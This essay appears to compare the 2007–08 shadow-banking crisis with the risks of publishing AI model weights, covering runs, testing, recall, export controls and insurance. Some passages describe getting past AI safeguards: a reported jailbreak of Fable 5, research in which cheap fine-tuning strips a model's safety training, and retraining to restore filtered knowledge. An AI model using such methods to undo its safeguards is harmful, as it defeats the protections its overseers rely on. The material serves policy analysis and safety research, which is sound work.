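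Spread over the whole fund, a total loss on the Lehman debt comes to about 1.3 cents a share. If 60 percent of the investors leave with a full dollar each, the same loss costs the rest about 3.2 cents a share, close to the cut that the fund announced. (Many who tried to leave did not get their money in time, so this shows the incentive rather than the final division of the loss.)

Investors in similar funds concluded that theirs could lose money too. They withdrew more than $300 billion, and even the soundest companies could no longer sell commercial paper, until the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve intervened. *Money Market Fund Reform Options* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 2010) attributes the run almost entirely to institutions rather than households. *Runs on Money Market Mutual Funds* (Schmidt, Timmermann and Wermers, 2016) also finds that daily withdrawals that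 week fit a model in which investors respond to what they expect others to do.

### Who paid for the conduits

Most lenders to conduits lost nothing. Acharya and colleagues found that only 2.5 percent of the commercial paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. Every investor with a liquidity guarantee received full repayment, although the loans behind the paper had lost value. The banks that had given the guarantees absorbed most of the loss, which Acharya and colleagues estimated at $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming the loans lost 5 to 15 percent of their value.

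Bank shareholders reacted quickly. In the three days around 9 August, shares in a bank whose conduit paper equalled its equity returned about 1.1 percentage points less than shares in a bank with no conduits. Over a month the difference was 2.3 percentage points.

The loans had left the banks' books, but the risk had stayed with firms that supervisors already regulated. This gave the banks a reason to check what their conduits bought, though not a strong enough one. It also meant that a regulator who wanted to correct the problem knew which firms to approach and could require them to hold capital against their guarantees.

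### Testing the conditions on published weights

None of the conditions for a run holds for a published model. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 gets a copy of the weights but no claim on Moonshot. When people stop using K3, Moonshot doesn't have to sell anything, and everyone else's copies work as well as before. The order of arrival doesn't matter either, because the last person to download the model gets the same file as the first.

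People could still rush to download a model if they expected a government to ban it, but this would increase the number of copies, whereas a run reduces lending. Criminals may also hurry to exploit a security hole before defenders fix it, which gives an advantage to whoever attacks first. But that race does not reduce the capability.

An AI company can suffer an ordinary financial run. If it depends on short-term loans and its lenders refuse to renew them, it may fail, and its hosted models may go offline. People who hold copies of its published weights could still run them without the company.

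### What is lost without a run

Creditors run when they expect losses, so a run can give warning before most of the damage has happened. The panic of 2007–08 also put reform on the agenda. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tightened the rules for money market funds in January 2010. In August 2012 the SEC's chairman announced that the agency would not vote on whether to propose deeper changes, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council had to press it to continue. But after September 2008 nobody could seriously claim that such funds were immune to runs.

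Leaked AI capability is more likely to cause separate frauds and break-ins, in different countries and months apart, than a run. Many victims won't know that the attacker used a model, let alone which one. Nobody has lent money against the model's safety, so no group of creditors has a reason to track these cases and withdraw their money. One very large attack would attract attention, but only once it was under way.

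The loss also falls on different people. If a criminal uses K3 to break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients bear the loss, although they had no part in deciding to publish the model. Neither Moonshot nor Anthropic guaranteed them anything, and Anthropic would not have to pay simply because K3 had learned from Claude's answers.

Companies that distribute open-weight models can also leave the risk with someone else. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security opinion article by a former State Department official who favours restrictions on Chinese models, gives Microsoft as an example. Microsoft says in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, including open-weight Chinese ones, and it leaves customers to assess their risk and safety. K3's licence requires firms that sell access to the model and have more than $20 million in annual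 revenue to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Such an agreement might set out who is liable for some kinds of harm, but it is unlikely to bind criminals who download the weights.

A court might hold a developer responsible in some cases. The victim would probably have to identify the model and show that it contributed to the harm, whereas a holder of guaranteed commercial paper only had to present the paper for payment.

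The effect on incentives is simple to write down. If a published model causes harm H, and its developer bears a share s of it, the developer has a financial reason to prevent only

s × H

The sponsoring banks' share of losses on conduit loans, s, was close to 1. For a developer that publishes weights, s is probably close to zero unless the law or fear for its reputation raises it. The gap is smaller if H includes the recession, because the banks never compensated the people who lost jobs and businesses. Even so, a bank that had guaranteed a conduit could expect to pay heavily when the conduit's loans failed, while a developer may pay nothing when a stranger misuses its model.

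### One flaw in many systems

The closest AI parallel to financial contagion is a flaw that many systems share because they use the same underlying model. Mehta treats this as the counterpart of banks that lend to one another or hold the same assets. He also lists training data, cloud providers and software tools as links between AI laboratories. He proposes a warning signal that would be triggered if, for example, the same method of getting around safeguards worked at two or more laboratories within a reporting period. He admits that nobody yet has the data to measure these links, and that bank supervisors needed decades of reporting to measure the links between banks.

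When companies share an AI model, they can all fail together, even if sharing doesn't raise the average risk. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an AI system with a 1 percent chance of containing a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, about 10 companies will have one, and the number will nearly always be between 1 and 20. If all 1,000 companies use the same model, there is a 99 percent chance that none of them has the flaw and a 1 percent chance that all of them do. The expected number is 10 either way, but a society that can cope with 10 failures at once may not be able to cope with 1,000.

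Real cases fall between these extremes, since companies modify a shared model and put different safeguards around it. There is some evidence of flaws in shared models. According to Just Security, the security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, became up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security holes when a request touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. A company that builds on R1 may inherit this weakness without knowing it. Nobody seems to have measured how many companies have it, or whether an attacker could exploit them all at once.

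If a flaw shared by many copies of a leaked model caused failures, they would be sudden and widespread, so a shared flaw is the main exception to the expectation that harm will arrive piecemeal. This would still differ from 2008, when trouble spread from subprime mortgages to securities that had no connection with housing because frightened lenders demanded more collateral for all kinds of loans. Gorton and Metrick call that spread "contagion". A company that stops using a flawed model doesn't make the model any worse for the others, and may help them by explaining why it stopped. Hosted models can have shared flaws too, and thousands of companies may depend on one of them. Its developer can repair the flaw for all of them, while companies that run their own copies each have to install the repair.

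### What outsiders can see

Shadow banking was more visible before 2007 than its name suggests. The Federal Reserve published figures for the total amount of asset-backed commercial paper, but many supervisors had missed the banks' exposure to it. Managers could also hide trouble while it was happening. The SEC alleged in *Reserve Management Company, Inc., Resrv Partners, Inc., Bruce Bent Sr* (2009), a notice of its lawsuit over the Reserve Primary Fund, that the managers had understated the volume of withdrawal requests and promised financial support they did not intend to give.

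Market prices revealed part of the risk. In Gorton and Metrick's account, an index tied to subprime mortgages already showed deterioration in early 2007, and a measure of banks' distrust of one another jumped that August. The price of conduit paper reacted only when the run began, but everyone could then see the change.

Mehta's point about missing market prices applies even more strongly to published weights than to the risks inside laboratories. The people who download K3 have no money at stake, and the people it may harm don't do business with the developer, so they can't demand a better price. This is why there is neither a market price to signal the risk nor a run.

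Direct testing can make up for some of the missing information, and open weights make testing easier because anyone with suitable hardware can examine the model without the developer's permission. A bank supervisor could not copy a conduit to test how it would behave in a panic.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 within a week of its launch, before Moonshot had released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used 41 recent security holes in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June. K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the target, while the leading models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks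 on average.

The testers also gave K3 access to a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

These results are good evidence of what K3 can do, but the assessment states some limits. The network had no defenders, triggering an alarm carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a route through it. The American models ran without the safeguards that their customers normally face, so the results compare the models' abilities rather than the products on sale. The way Moonshot hosted K3 restricted the testers to a selection of their tests. Publishing the weights would remove that obstacle, and AISI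 planned to then put K3 through the broader programme it had used for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Somebody still has to do the tests and publish the results. The Just Security article reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the findings stayed inside the government for months. It suggests that $60 million a year would pay for a solid programme, including regular tests of Chinese models. That is small compared with even the lowest estimate of the banks' conduit losses, though the comparison does not show how much harm the tests would prevent.

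No test of a model shows who is using it or for what. The developer of a hosted model can search its records for suspicious requests, as Anthropic did when it attributed millions of exchanges to Moonshot. K3's licence lets other organisations run the model on their own equipment, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes, and Moonshot need not receive any record of how they use it. A government can therefore learn that K3 completes a simulated break-in one time in ten without knowing whether anyone has used it to attempt a real one. It depends on victims to notice and report attacks, and on investigators to work out which model the attacker used.

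## Can a capability be recalled once its weights are public?

After the 2008 crisis, governments brought much of shadow banking back under regulation. They could because the firms still kept accounts, needed short-term funding and had managers regulators could instruct. A person who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer, so a government that regrets a release has far fewer ways to reverse it.

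### How lending came back under bank rules

On 21 September 2008, six days after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve allowed Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies. Both were investment banks that relied heavily on repo, and the SEC supervised them more lightly than a bank regulator would have. The change placed them under the Federal Reserve and its capital rules. Both firms had applied for it voluntarily as their short-term lenders were leaving, since it gave them surer access to central bank loans and made it easier to take insured deposits.

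An accounting change brought conduits back onto banks' balance sheets. In June 2009, US standard-setters issued a rule requiring a company to include a legal shell in its own accounts if the company directs the shell's most important activities and stands to bear significant losses or receive significant gains from it. A bank that ran a conduit and guaranteed its commercial paper usually met both conditions. Most large banks applied the rule from January 2010, and bank regulators withdrew an exemption that had let banks leave such conduits out of their capital calculations. After a transition, banks again needed about $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary loans in these conduits, up from 80 cents.

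Money market funds took longer. Since October 2016, funds that hold company debt and serve institutions have had to let their share price move with the value of their holdings, which removes most of the reward for leaving first. By the time the rule took effect, investors had moved about $1 trillion into funds that hold government debt. The remaining funds still had heavy withdrawals in March 2020 and needed the Federal Reserve's help, so in 2023 the SEC made them hold more assets they could sell quickly and charge fees when withdrawals are large.

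The return was only partial. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, estimates that nonbanks held about $257 trillion at the end of 2024, around half of the world's financial assets. Much of this belongs to pension funds, insurers and ordinary investment funds, which are not shadow banks. The Board's narrower measure, which counts only activities that may carry bank-like risks, was about $70 trillion at the end of 2023. New lending also kept moving out of banks while older business came back, as the growth of nonbank mortgage lenders shows.

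### Switching off Fable 5

A hosted model is the AI case most like a regulated bank, because one company controls every running copy. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department restricted access to both. Fable is Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which required an export licence before any foreign person could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers.

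The order did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the discovery came from a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor security holes, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government has not published its evidence.

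The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned to the public from 1 July, while Mythos went back only to vetted American organisations. Neither the department nor Anthropic described any technical changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic had fixed the flaw or officials had come to think it less serious. The 1 July date in the dispute over Kimi K3 therefore marks Fable's return to the public, not its first release. Moonshot could also have accessed Fable for a few days in early June, which slightly weakens the timing objection.

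If the order was a mistake, it cost Anthropic under three weeks of sales and, as critics complained at the time, gave Chinese developers some time to catch up. A government can reasonably act on thin evidence when it can reverse the decision with so little harm done. But the order stopped only further use. Customers still had the answers they had received, programs Fable had written still worked, and anyone who had collected its output for distillation could still train on it.

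### Copies that outlived a withdrawal

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, and some did, but the files were also circulating on file-sharing networks, which have no single operator to ask. Within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

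Microsoft researchers published the WizardLM-2 models in April 2024 and took them down about a day later, explaining that they had forgotten to test them for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the weights and put them back online. In September 2025, Microsoft also disabled the code page for VibeVoice, a recently released model that generates long recordings of speech, because people were using the software in ways the company had not intended. Copies of the larger version stayed available from other users' accounts.

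LLaMA spread against Meta's wishes, so Meta could claim that the copies infringed its rights. Microsoft had little legal ground for a similar claim, because it had released the other models under licences that let anyone keep and share them. These withdrawals all probably reduced casual use, since many people look no further than the official page, but they did little to stop anyone determined to get the model.

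Newer models are harder to keep on a home computer. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to K3, take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, still too large for a single consumer machine. As a result, there may be fewer private copies of K3.1 Pro than of LLaMA, but a well-equipped company or criminal group needs only one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI's warning that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

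### What Article 93 can reach

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can discuss the matter with the developer first, and if the developer of a systemic-risk model offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026.

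The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, but not separately for models. Withdrawal means keeping a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. The developer of a hosted model can do all of this, as Anthropic did with Fable. The developer of an open-weight model can delete its download page, close its own hosted version to Europeans and hold back the next release. But it has no reliable list of who holds copies and no way to disable those copies.

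European authorities can also act against a company in the EU that sells a product built on the model, because that company has its own legal duties. They can do very little about a private copy on a server outside Europe. If the developer is also outside Europe and earns little there, the Commission may struggle to collect the fine.

The word "recall" comes from product safety, where owners usually want to cooperate. People return a car with faulty brakes because the brakes endanger them. If a government recalled a model because it was too good at breaking into computers, the people who wanted to use it for that would be the least likely to return it.

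### Control before release

If nobody can recall published weights, developers and governments have full control only until the weights are published. In the United States, the debate has mostly been about hosted models. In late June 2026, OpenAI agreed to a government request to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first, though it said such oversight should not become permanent. Anthropic had proposed giving the government standing authority to block leading models that fail independent safety tests. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, White House adviser David Sacks answered that other countries would not follow American rules and that approval requirements would help China. His objection has some force for open weights, because no American regulator could have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3. The Chinese government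 could have stopped it, and in October it proposed rules for such releases.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the draft, which would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. The draft would ban the export of some, including programs that generate malicious code above a given standard and models trained on what China classes as "core data", and require a licence for others. The licence requirement would cover the weights, source code and design of any large model that meets at least one of three thresholds. ChinaTalk worked out how these thresholds applied to the models Chinese companies had released by 20 October.

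| Threshold in the draft | Chinese models that met it |
|---|---|
| Training of at least 10^26 operations | None; the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 |
| At least 2 trillion parameters (individual weights) | Four, including Kimi K3 |
| Global top ten in certain capabilities or measures of use | Depends on the ranking |

The parameter count matters most in practice. Chinese developers are short of computing power, and many build models that use only a small part of their weights at a time. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses about 104 billion of them at each step, so its training takes far less computing than its size suggests. ChinaTalk also points out that developers could design models to fall just below 2 trillion parameters. The ranking test is harder to evade but very vague, since the draft names no ranking organisation and a high place on a single narrow measure might be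 enough.

The draft treats hosted access and published weights differently. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, a commerce ministry spokesman explains that the rules apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreigner who uses a Chinese model through an app or over the internet doesn't receive the technology, so that use needs no licence. Installing the model on servers abroad generally requires one.

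Publishing restricted weights would need a licence too, but the ministry says it would grant one automatically, almost as soon as the company reports the release. Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that China has no established procedure for granting automatic licences for technology exports. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. He expects open releases to continue under the draft, with officials more interested in monitoring than stopping them, but warns that the government could later use the same procedure to delay or block a release.

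The draft also exempts any AI technology that is already public, since such technology is hard to recall and a ban on exporting a file that anyone can download would achieve nothing. But a company that publishes before the final version takes effect needs no licence, so announcing the rule could speed up the releases it is meant to control. Goodhart's boundary problem usually concerns firms that move to escape a rule already in force, but here the incentive to avoid the rule begins when the government announces it.

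### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the interim rule

Companies have had to register covered exports with the commerce ministry since 16 October, and must do so until the new list takes effect. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) gives licensing model weights for use abroad as an example of an export that needs registration, and the law firm warns companies not to rely yet on the draft's easier procedures. It is less clear whether free downloads need registration, because they involve no contract with a foreign customer. But the registration form has a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases.

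*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports a claim from an account linked to Chinese state television that both companies had registered within a week and could publish models and license them overseas. Neither company had confirmed this at the time.

Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro that same week and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Inc. Russia noted in October that it was not known whether the registration rule would cover them. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available to download. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the draft's threshold. It is unclear whether Moonshot registered the release, but the interim rule evidently did not prevent it.

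The consultation ended on 15 November. Two days later, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), an opinion article in a state newspaper, still called the controls "proposed". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) did the same on 3 December. If the ministries adopt the draft as it stands, K3.1 Pro will count as public technology and the controls will not cover it. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) points out that the rules also would not require anyone to stop using older Chinese weights.

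### Licensing weights and free speech in the United States

An American licensing system would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that the legal status of weights is uncertain, but that any system for licensing them should still include First Amendment protections.

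The closest precedents concern encryption software, which Americans in the 1990s often needed a licence to publish online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that source code was expression and that the licensing system was unlawful. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before a final decision. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning applies less clearly to weights. Researchers share and study them, but people don't read the numbers to learn what the author thinks, and a court could decide that weights are more like a machine part than a text.

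If weights are speech, blocking their release in advance becomes a serious legal problem. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that stop publication beforehand, and have long preferred penalties afterwards in most cases. But a later penalty, though it may deter the developer, cannot undo the release, which is the main practical argument for acting early.

The Supreme Court has allowed some advance licensing under strict conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, it required a quick decision and prompt review by a court, and placed the burden of proof on the censor. A similar system for weights would need safety tests that produce usable evidence within days or weeks. UK AISI and CAISI completed a preliminary assessment of K3's hacking abilities in under a week, but a preliminary result may not be enough to justify a ban.

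### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer can also make a model less dangerous before publishing it, usually by training it to refuse harmful requests, but people who hold the weights can undo this cheaply. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 on extra training for one of Meta's models. The model then refused only about 1 percent of the harmful requests in one of their tests. Refusal training makes a model less likely to use its harmful knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights, so a little more training brings it out again.

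Filtering the training data works earlier, by keeping the knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some, they first removed text about biology that could help someone build a weapon. They used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents, then a small language model to select which of those to discard. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training, and the filtered models performed as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

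O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back, as an attacker with the weights would, by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this retraining as models whose safeguards were added after training. This is probably the best evidence that a developer can build a lasting limit into open weights.

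An important weakness of filtering training data is that the filtered models could still use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues placed it in the prompt, as a search tool might. An attacker who can find the right documents may therefore not need a model that has memorised them. The models were also much smaller than K3, and a much larger model might use the remaining science to work out some of what the filter removed.

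Hacking is harder to filter than biology because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Moonshot tried to filter it from K3.1 Pro by removing hacking-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting security holes, K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model therefore failed twice as often, but it still did better than K3. Nobody has independently checked these results. Even after filtering, K3.1 Pro scored far higher on the same test than GLM-5.3, one of its main Chinese rivals, which scored 57.1 percent, though a recent version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent, according to Moonshot figures reproduced by ITHome.

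Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would increase hacking ability beyond what the most advanced models can already do. This standard is lenient if those models include hosted ones, whose safeguards and monitoring make their abilities harder to misuse. It would permit an open model almost as capable as the best hosted one, and the limit would rise whenever a hosted competitor improved.

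OpenAI used a stricter test before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The result was still less capable than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, and only slightly better at biology than other open models of the time. This kind of test is much more informative than testing the model as published, since anyone can retrain the model after release. But it covers only the methods known at the time, and people can apply better ones to the same weights years later.

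### How long a release matters

Weights last indefinitely, but the harm they can do often declines. Software companies fix security holes, banks learn to recognise a new kind of fraud, and newer models overtake older ones. LLaMA caused alarm in 2023, but hardly anyone would now gain from recalling it.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the rate of decline. Suppose a model causes harm h in its first month and the monthly harm then falls by a constant share d. If a government could remove every copy after m months, it would prevent

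h × (1 − d)^m / d

The table uses invented figures, with 10 units of harm in the first month and a perfect recall after three months.

| Monthly decline | Total harm with no recall | Harm that the recall would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 471 |
| 10% | 100 | 73 |
| 50% | 20 | 2.5 |

When the harm from a public model halves every month, a government loses little by being unable to recall it, because most of the damage comes before the government could act. If the harm instead falls by only 2 percent a month, nearly all of it is still to come at that point, and the decision to publish matters a great deal.

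How long a capability stays dangerous after its weights are public depends on how quickly defenses improve. Most people's browsers update themselves, so a model that is good at exploiting today's browser flaws loses some of its value to attackers quickly. Hospitals and factories may run old software for a decade, and the same model could remain dangerous to them for much of that time. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen probably loses its value even more slowly, because better vaccines and detection take years to develop.

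Newer models make an old one matter less, but they do not necessarily make anyone safer. Once K3.1 Pro was available, criminals had less reason to use K3, so recalling K3 would have achieved less, but the criminals had a better tool. Only improved defences reduce the harm itself. An old model's importance may also not decline steadily, because people can train its weights further or connect them to better software. A model that seemed harmless when its developer published it may become more capable before it becomes obsolete.

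## Is there a lender of last resort for AI?

No institution can do for a leaked AI capability what a central bank does for a bank run. A bank facing a run needs cash, which a central bank can create, lend and later get back. A government could pay the victims of a leaked model, help them repair their systems or rescue a failing AI company, but the capability would stay with whoever had copied it.

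### Bagehot's rule

Walter Bagehot set out the classic rule for stopping a panic in *Lombard Street* (1873). The central bank should lend as much as borrowers ask for, at a high rate of interest, provided they are solvent and offer good security. Bagehot called the high rate a "heavy fine on unreasonable timidity", because it discourages people from borrowing when they don't need to. Under the classical version of the rule, as *Arresting Financial Crises* summarises it, the central bank should also announce its policy before any panic and lend only for short periods. The Bank of England broadly followed this practice in the last third of the nineteenth century, and after 1866 Britain had no general banking panic for the rest of the century.

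The rule works because a run harms a sound bank by forcing it to sell loans cheaply. In a 2009 speech, Madigan (2009), a Federal Reserve official, explained that a virtually unlimited source of cash can prevent these fire sales. The earlier example of 100 depositors shows how. Their bank holds loans that will pay $110 in a year but fetch only $80 today. Suppose the central bank lends it whatever cash it needs at 5 percent, so that it can keep the loans. If n depositors leave with a dollar each, each of the others receives next year

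(110 − 1.05n) / (100 − n)

The last column of the table shows what happens with the same central bank loan if the bank has lent badly and its loans will pay only $90.

| Depositors who withdraw today | Others get, if the bank must sell loans | Others get, with a central bank loan | The same, if the loans are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.10 | $1.10 | $0.90 |
| 20 | $1.03 | $1.11 | $0.86 |
| 40 | $0.92 | $1.13 | $0.80 |
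| 60 | $0.69 | $1.18 | $0.68 |
| 80 | $0.00 | $1.30 | $0.30 |

When the loans are good and the central bank will lend against them, people do better by waiting however many others leave, so nobody has a reason to join a run. A credible promise to lend may therefore stop the run before the central bank has lent anything. When the loans are bad, the central bank's cash only changes who bears the loss. People who leave early are repaid in full, and those who stay lose more than if everyone had waited. This is why Bagehot limited the rule to solvent borrowers, although in a panic a central bank often can't tell which ones are.

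### How the rule reached shadow banks

In September 2008 the US government extended this kind of protection to money market funds, which had no right to borrow from the Federal Reserve. On 19 September, three days after the Reserve Primary Fund cut its share price, the Treasury offered to guarantee investors' existing balances in other funds. It set aside $50 billion for the guarantee, which eventually covered more than $3 trillion. The Treasury paid no claims and collected about $1.2 billion in fees.

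The Federal Reserve dealt with the funds' need for cash. It had approved a plan to lend to them directly, but Madigan recalled that the industry warned the funds would not borrow. Borrowing would have given investors another reason to leave, because debt magnifies losses for those who stay. The Federal Reserve instead lent to banks, which used the money to buy asset-backed commercial paper from the funds. *The Federal Reserve's Response to the Global Financial Crisis* (2023) dates the first of these loans to 22 September, and they reached roughly $150 billion within about ten days. A second programme bought three-month paper from the companies and conduits that issued it. Its holdings peaked at about $350 billion in January 2009.

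The borrowers repaid both programmes with interest. From October 2008, the European Central Bank went further and let ordinary banks borrow as much as they wanted (*Stylized facts in money markets*, 2024).

When investors rushed out of money market funds again in March 2020, the Federal Reserve revived both programmes within days. This time its loans to buy the funds' assets peaked at just over $50 billion, and its holdings of commercial paper stayed below $5 billion. The Treasury provided $10 billion for each programme to absorb losses. The programmes may have been smaller this time partly because announcing them restored confidence, although the Federal Reserve was also buying enormous amounts of government bonds.

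None of this lending could restore the value of bad assets. The Treasury's guarantee excluded the Reserve Primary Fund, which had taken a real loss on Lehman's debt. The Treasury also bought about $205 billion of shares in banks to strengthen those that had lost too much of their own capital. These purchases put taxpayers' money at risk in a way that a well-secured loan does not.

### Why more money does not cure a leak

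Suppose criminals use a downloaded model to break into a hospital's network, copy the patients' records and lock the staff out. A government can pay for the new equipment and temporary staff the hospital needs, but the money won't make the copied records private again or help a patient whose treatment came too late. A sound bank that gets cash in time can avoid the loss altogether, whereas the hospital has already suffered part of its loss when it asks for help.

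The hospital also needs things that no authority can create at will, such as experienced engineers and tested repairs. Central banks faced a similar problem in crises in Argentina, Mexico and South-East Asia. They could not lend freely because local banks had borrowed in foreign currencies, which the central banks could not issue. A government responding to a wave of AI-assisted attacks has few of the specialists it needs, even though it has plenty of its own currency.

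Repayment makes a financial rescue much cheaper than it looks. The Federal Reserve could lend hundreds of billions of dollars because it expected to get the money back. A government that pays for a hospital's recovery does not get the money back, and it will have to pay again after the next attack.

A promise of help also does less to stop an attack than to stop a bank run. Depositors stop withdrawing when they know their money is safe, but a government promise to compensate victims gives criminals no reason to stop. They may even demand larger ransoms if they think the government will pay.

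These differences strengthen the case for acting before a release. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that if the companies' warnings are right, some AI harms will be irreversible and money will not make up for them. Because a court can act only afterwards, he wants tests before release and ways to halt a dangerous model, though neither would help with weights already public.

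### Government as insurer

Much of the thinking about government insurance for AI starts from nuclear power. American companies hesitated to build reactors in the 1950s because a single accident could have cost more than they or their insurers could pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divided the cost of an accident into layers, with private insurance paying first and a federal guarantee after that, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes. Congress later added a layer that nuclear operators pay for together.

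According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), insurers now cover about the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, plant operators together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. On those figures, a $20 billion accident would leave about $6.5 billion for the government. The operators pay most of their joint share only after an accident, so each has a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants.

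Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a similar role for government in AI disasters too large for private insurers. Every developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run. He criticises the government's old nuclear fees for depending only on a plant's power output, which gave its operator no reason to run it more safely. His AI fees would instead depend on risk estimates from a regular survey of experts, including the developers.

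Developers would want to report low risks, so he suggests paying respondents through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. In its standard form, the main part of the score for an answer is

ln(actual share / predicted share)

If 30 percent of experts say that a disaster is likely but the group predicted that 15 percent would, that answer scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The opposite answer, which 70 percent gave and the group expected from 85 percent, scores about −0.19. An expert who expects most others to answer honestly does best by answering honestly too. A developer could still gain more from a lower fee than from a good score, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answer when calculating that developer's fee.

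Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research by matching developers' contributions. The matching formula adds up the square roots of the contributions to a project and squares the total. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives $16 million, of which $12 million comes from the government. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing, because only one company has shown that it values the work. Trout admits that both methods need more testing, and both are open to collusion. He also notes that neither a government nor a company could pay for a disaster that threatened human survival.

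This would be a sensible way to make a developer pay for its own risks, but capability often leaks to developers outside the scheme. An American programme could charge Anthropic for training Claude, but it could not easily charge Moonshot for training K3. If Anthropic's fees also had to compensate K3's victims, American developers would be paying for a competitor's risks. That would raise the cost of staying inside the regulatory perimeter and strengthen the incentive Goodhart described to leave it.

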